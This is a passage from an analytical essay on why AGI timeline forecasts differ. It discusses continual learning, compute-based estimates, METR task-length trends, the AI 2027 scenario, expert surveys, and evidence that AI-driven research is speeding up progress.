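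Current models also stop learning when training ends because, as Transformer puts it, developers then freeze their parameters. The harness can preserve notes and reasoning during a game, and that was enough on ARC-AGI-3. But a person who starts a new job keeps what they learn for years and combines it with everything else they know. The premise that AGI needs only the present sort of training depends on whether notes can replace this kind of learning, and a game that ends after a few levels can't test that.

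Musser also quotes the AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel, who found that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. The mathematical results count against this as a general claim, because Astra's predecessor found proofs that specialists had failed to find. His experience may still be typical of everyday work, which rarely involves proving conjectures.

### Why forecasts differ by decades

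Some forecasters base their predictions on compute. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra drew partly on comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. She then projected when somebody could afford that much compute as hardware got cheaper, methods improved and budgets grew. Her median estimate was around 2050. Such forecasts assume that enough compute will produce the required abilities, so they rely on all the premises about structure without testing them.

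Others extend a trend in what models can do. For each model, METR estimates the length of programming task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Lee gives 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, so the length doubled every three months. But METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the doubling time anywhere from about eight months to about six weeks. Extending the trend for several years multiplies this uncertainty, and also requires assuming that long programming tasks are a fair substitute for the other things people do.

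The forecasts with the shortest timelines to AGI assume that AI speeds up AI research. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In its scenario, AI systems take over the work of improving AI during 2027. The table below uses a simple calculation to show how much this assumption matters. It gives the number of years until AGI for different amounts of remaining progress, measured in years at the pace before the speedup.

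| Distance at the old pace | Pace never changes | Pace doubles once, now | Pace doubles now and again every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 40 years | 40 | 20 | 3.9 |
| 80 years | 80 | 40 | 4.8 |

A more demanding definition of AGI can push the date back by decades if progress doesn't accelerate, but it hardly matters if progress accelerates steadily, because each doubling of the distance then adds less than a year. Two people who agree about how far today's models are from AGI can therefore disagree by a generation about when it will arrive, if they expect different rates of acceleration.

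Surveys of experts tend to give later dates partly because of the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Many respondents evidently didn't have a single, consistent model of how AI would progress. Their answers also predate reasoning models and everything Astra has done.

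There is now some evidence that AI progress is accelerating. METR investigated research at Anthropic in 2026, with access to internal information. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. He puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the increase could be modest. Its estimate relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no threshold for AGI.

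A doubling so far also doesn't show that the pace will double again. Suppose half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed unless they got more compute or learned as much from smaller experiments. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This point matters most to the forecasts with the shortest timelines, but outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is because Anthropic redacted part of the analysis of bottlenecks.
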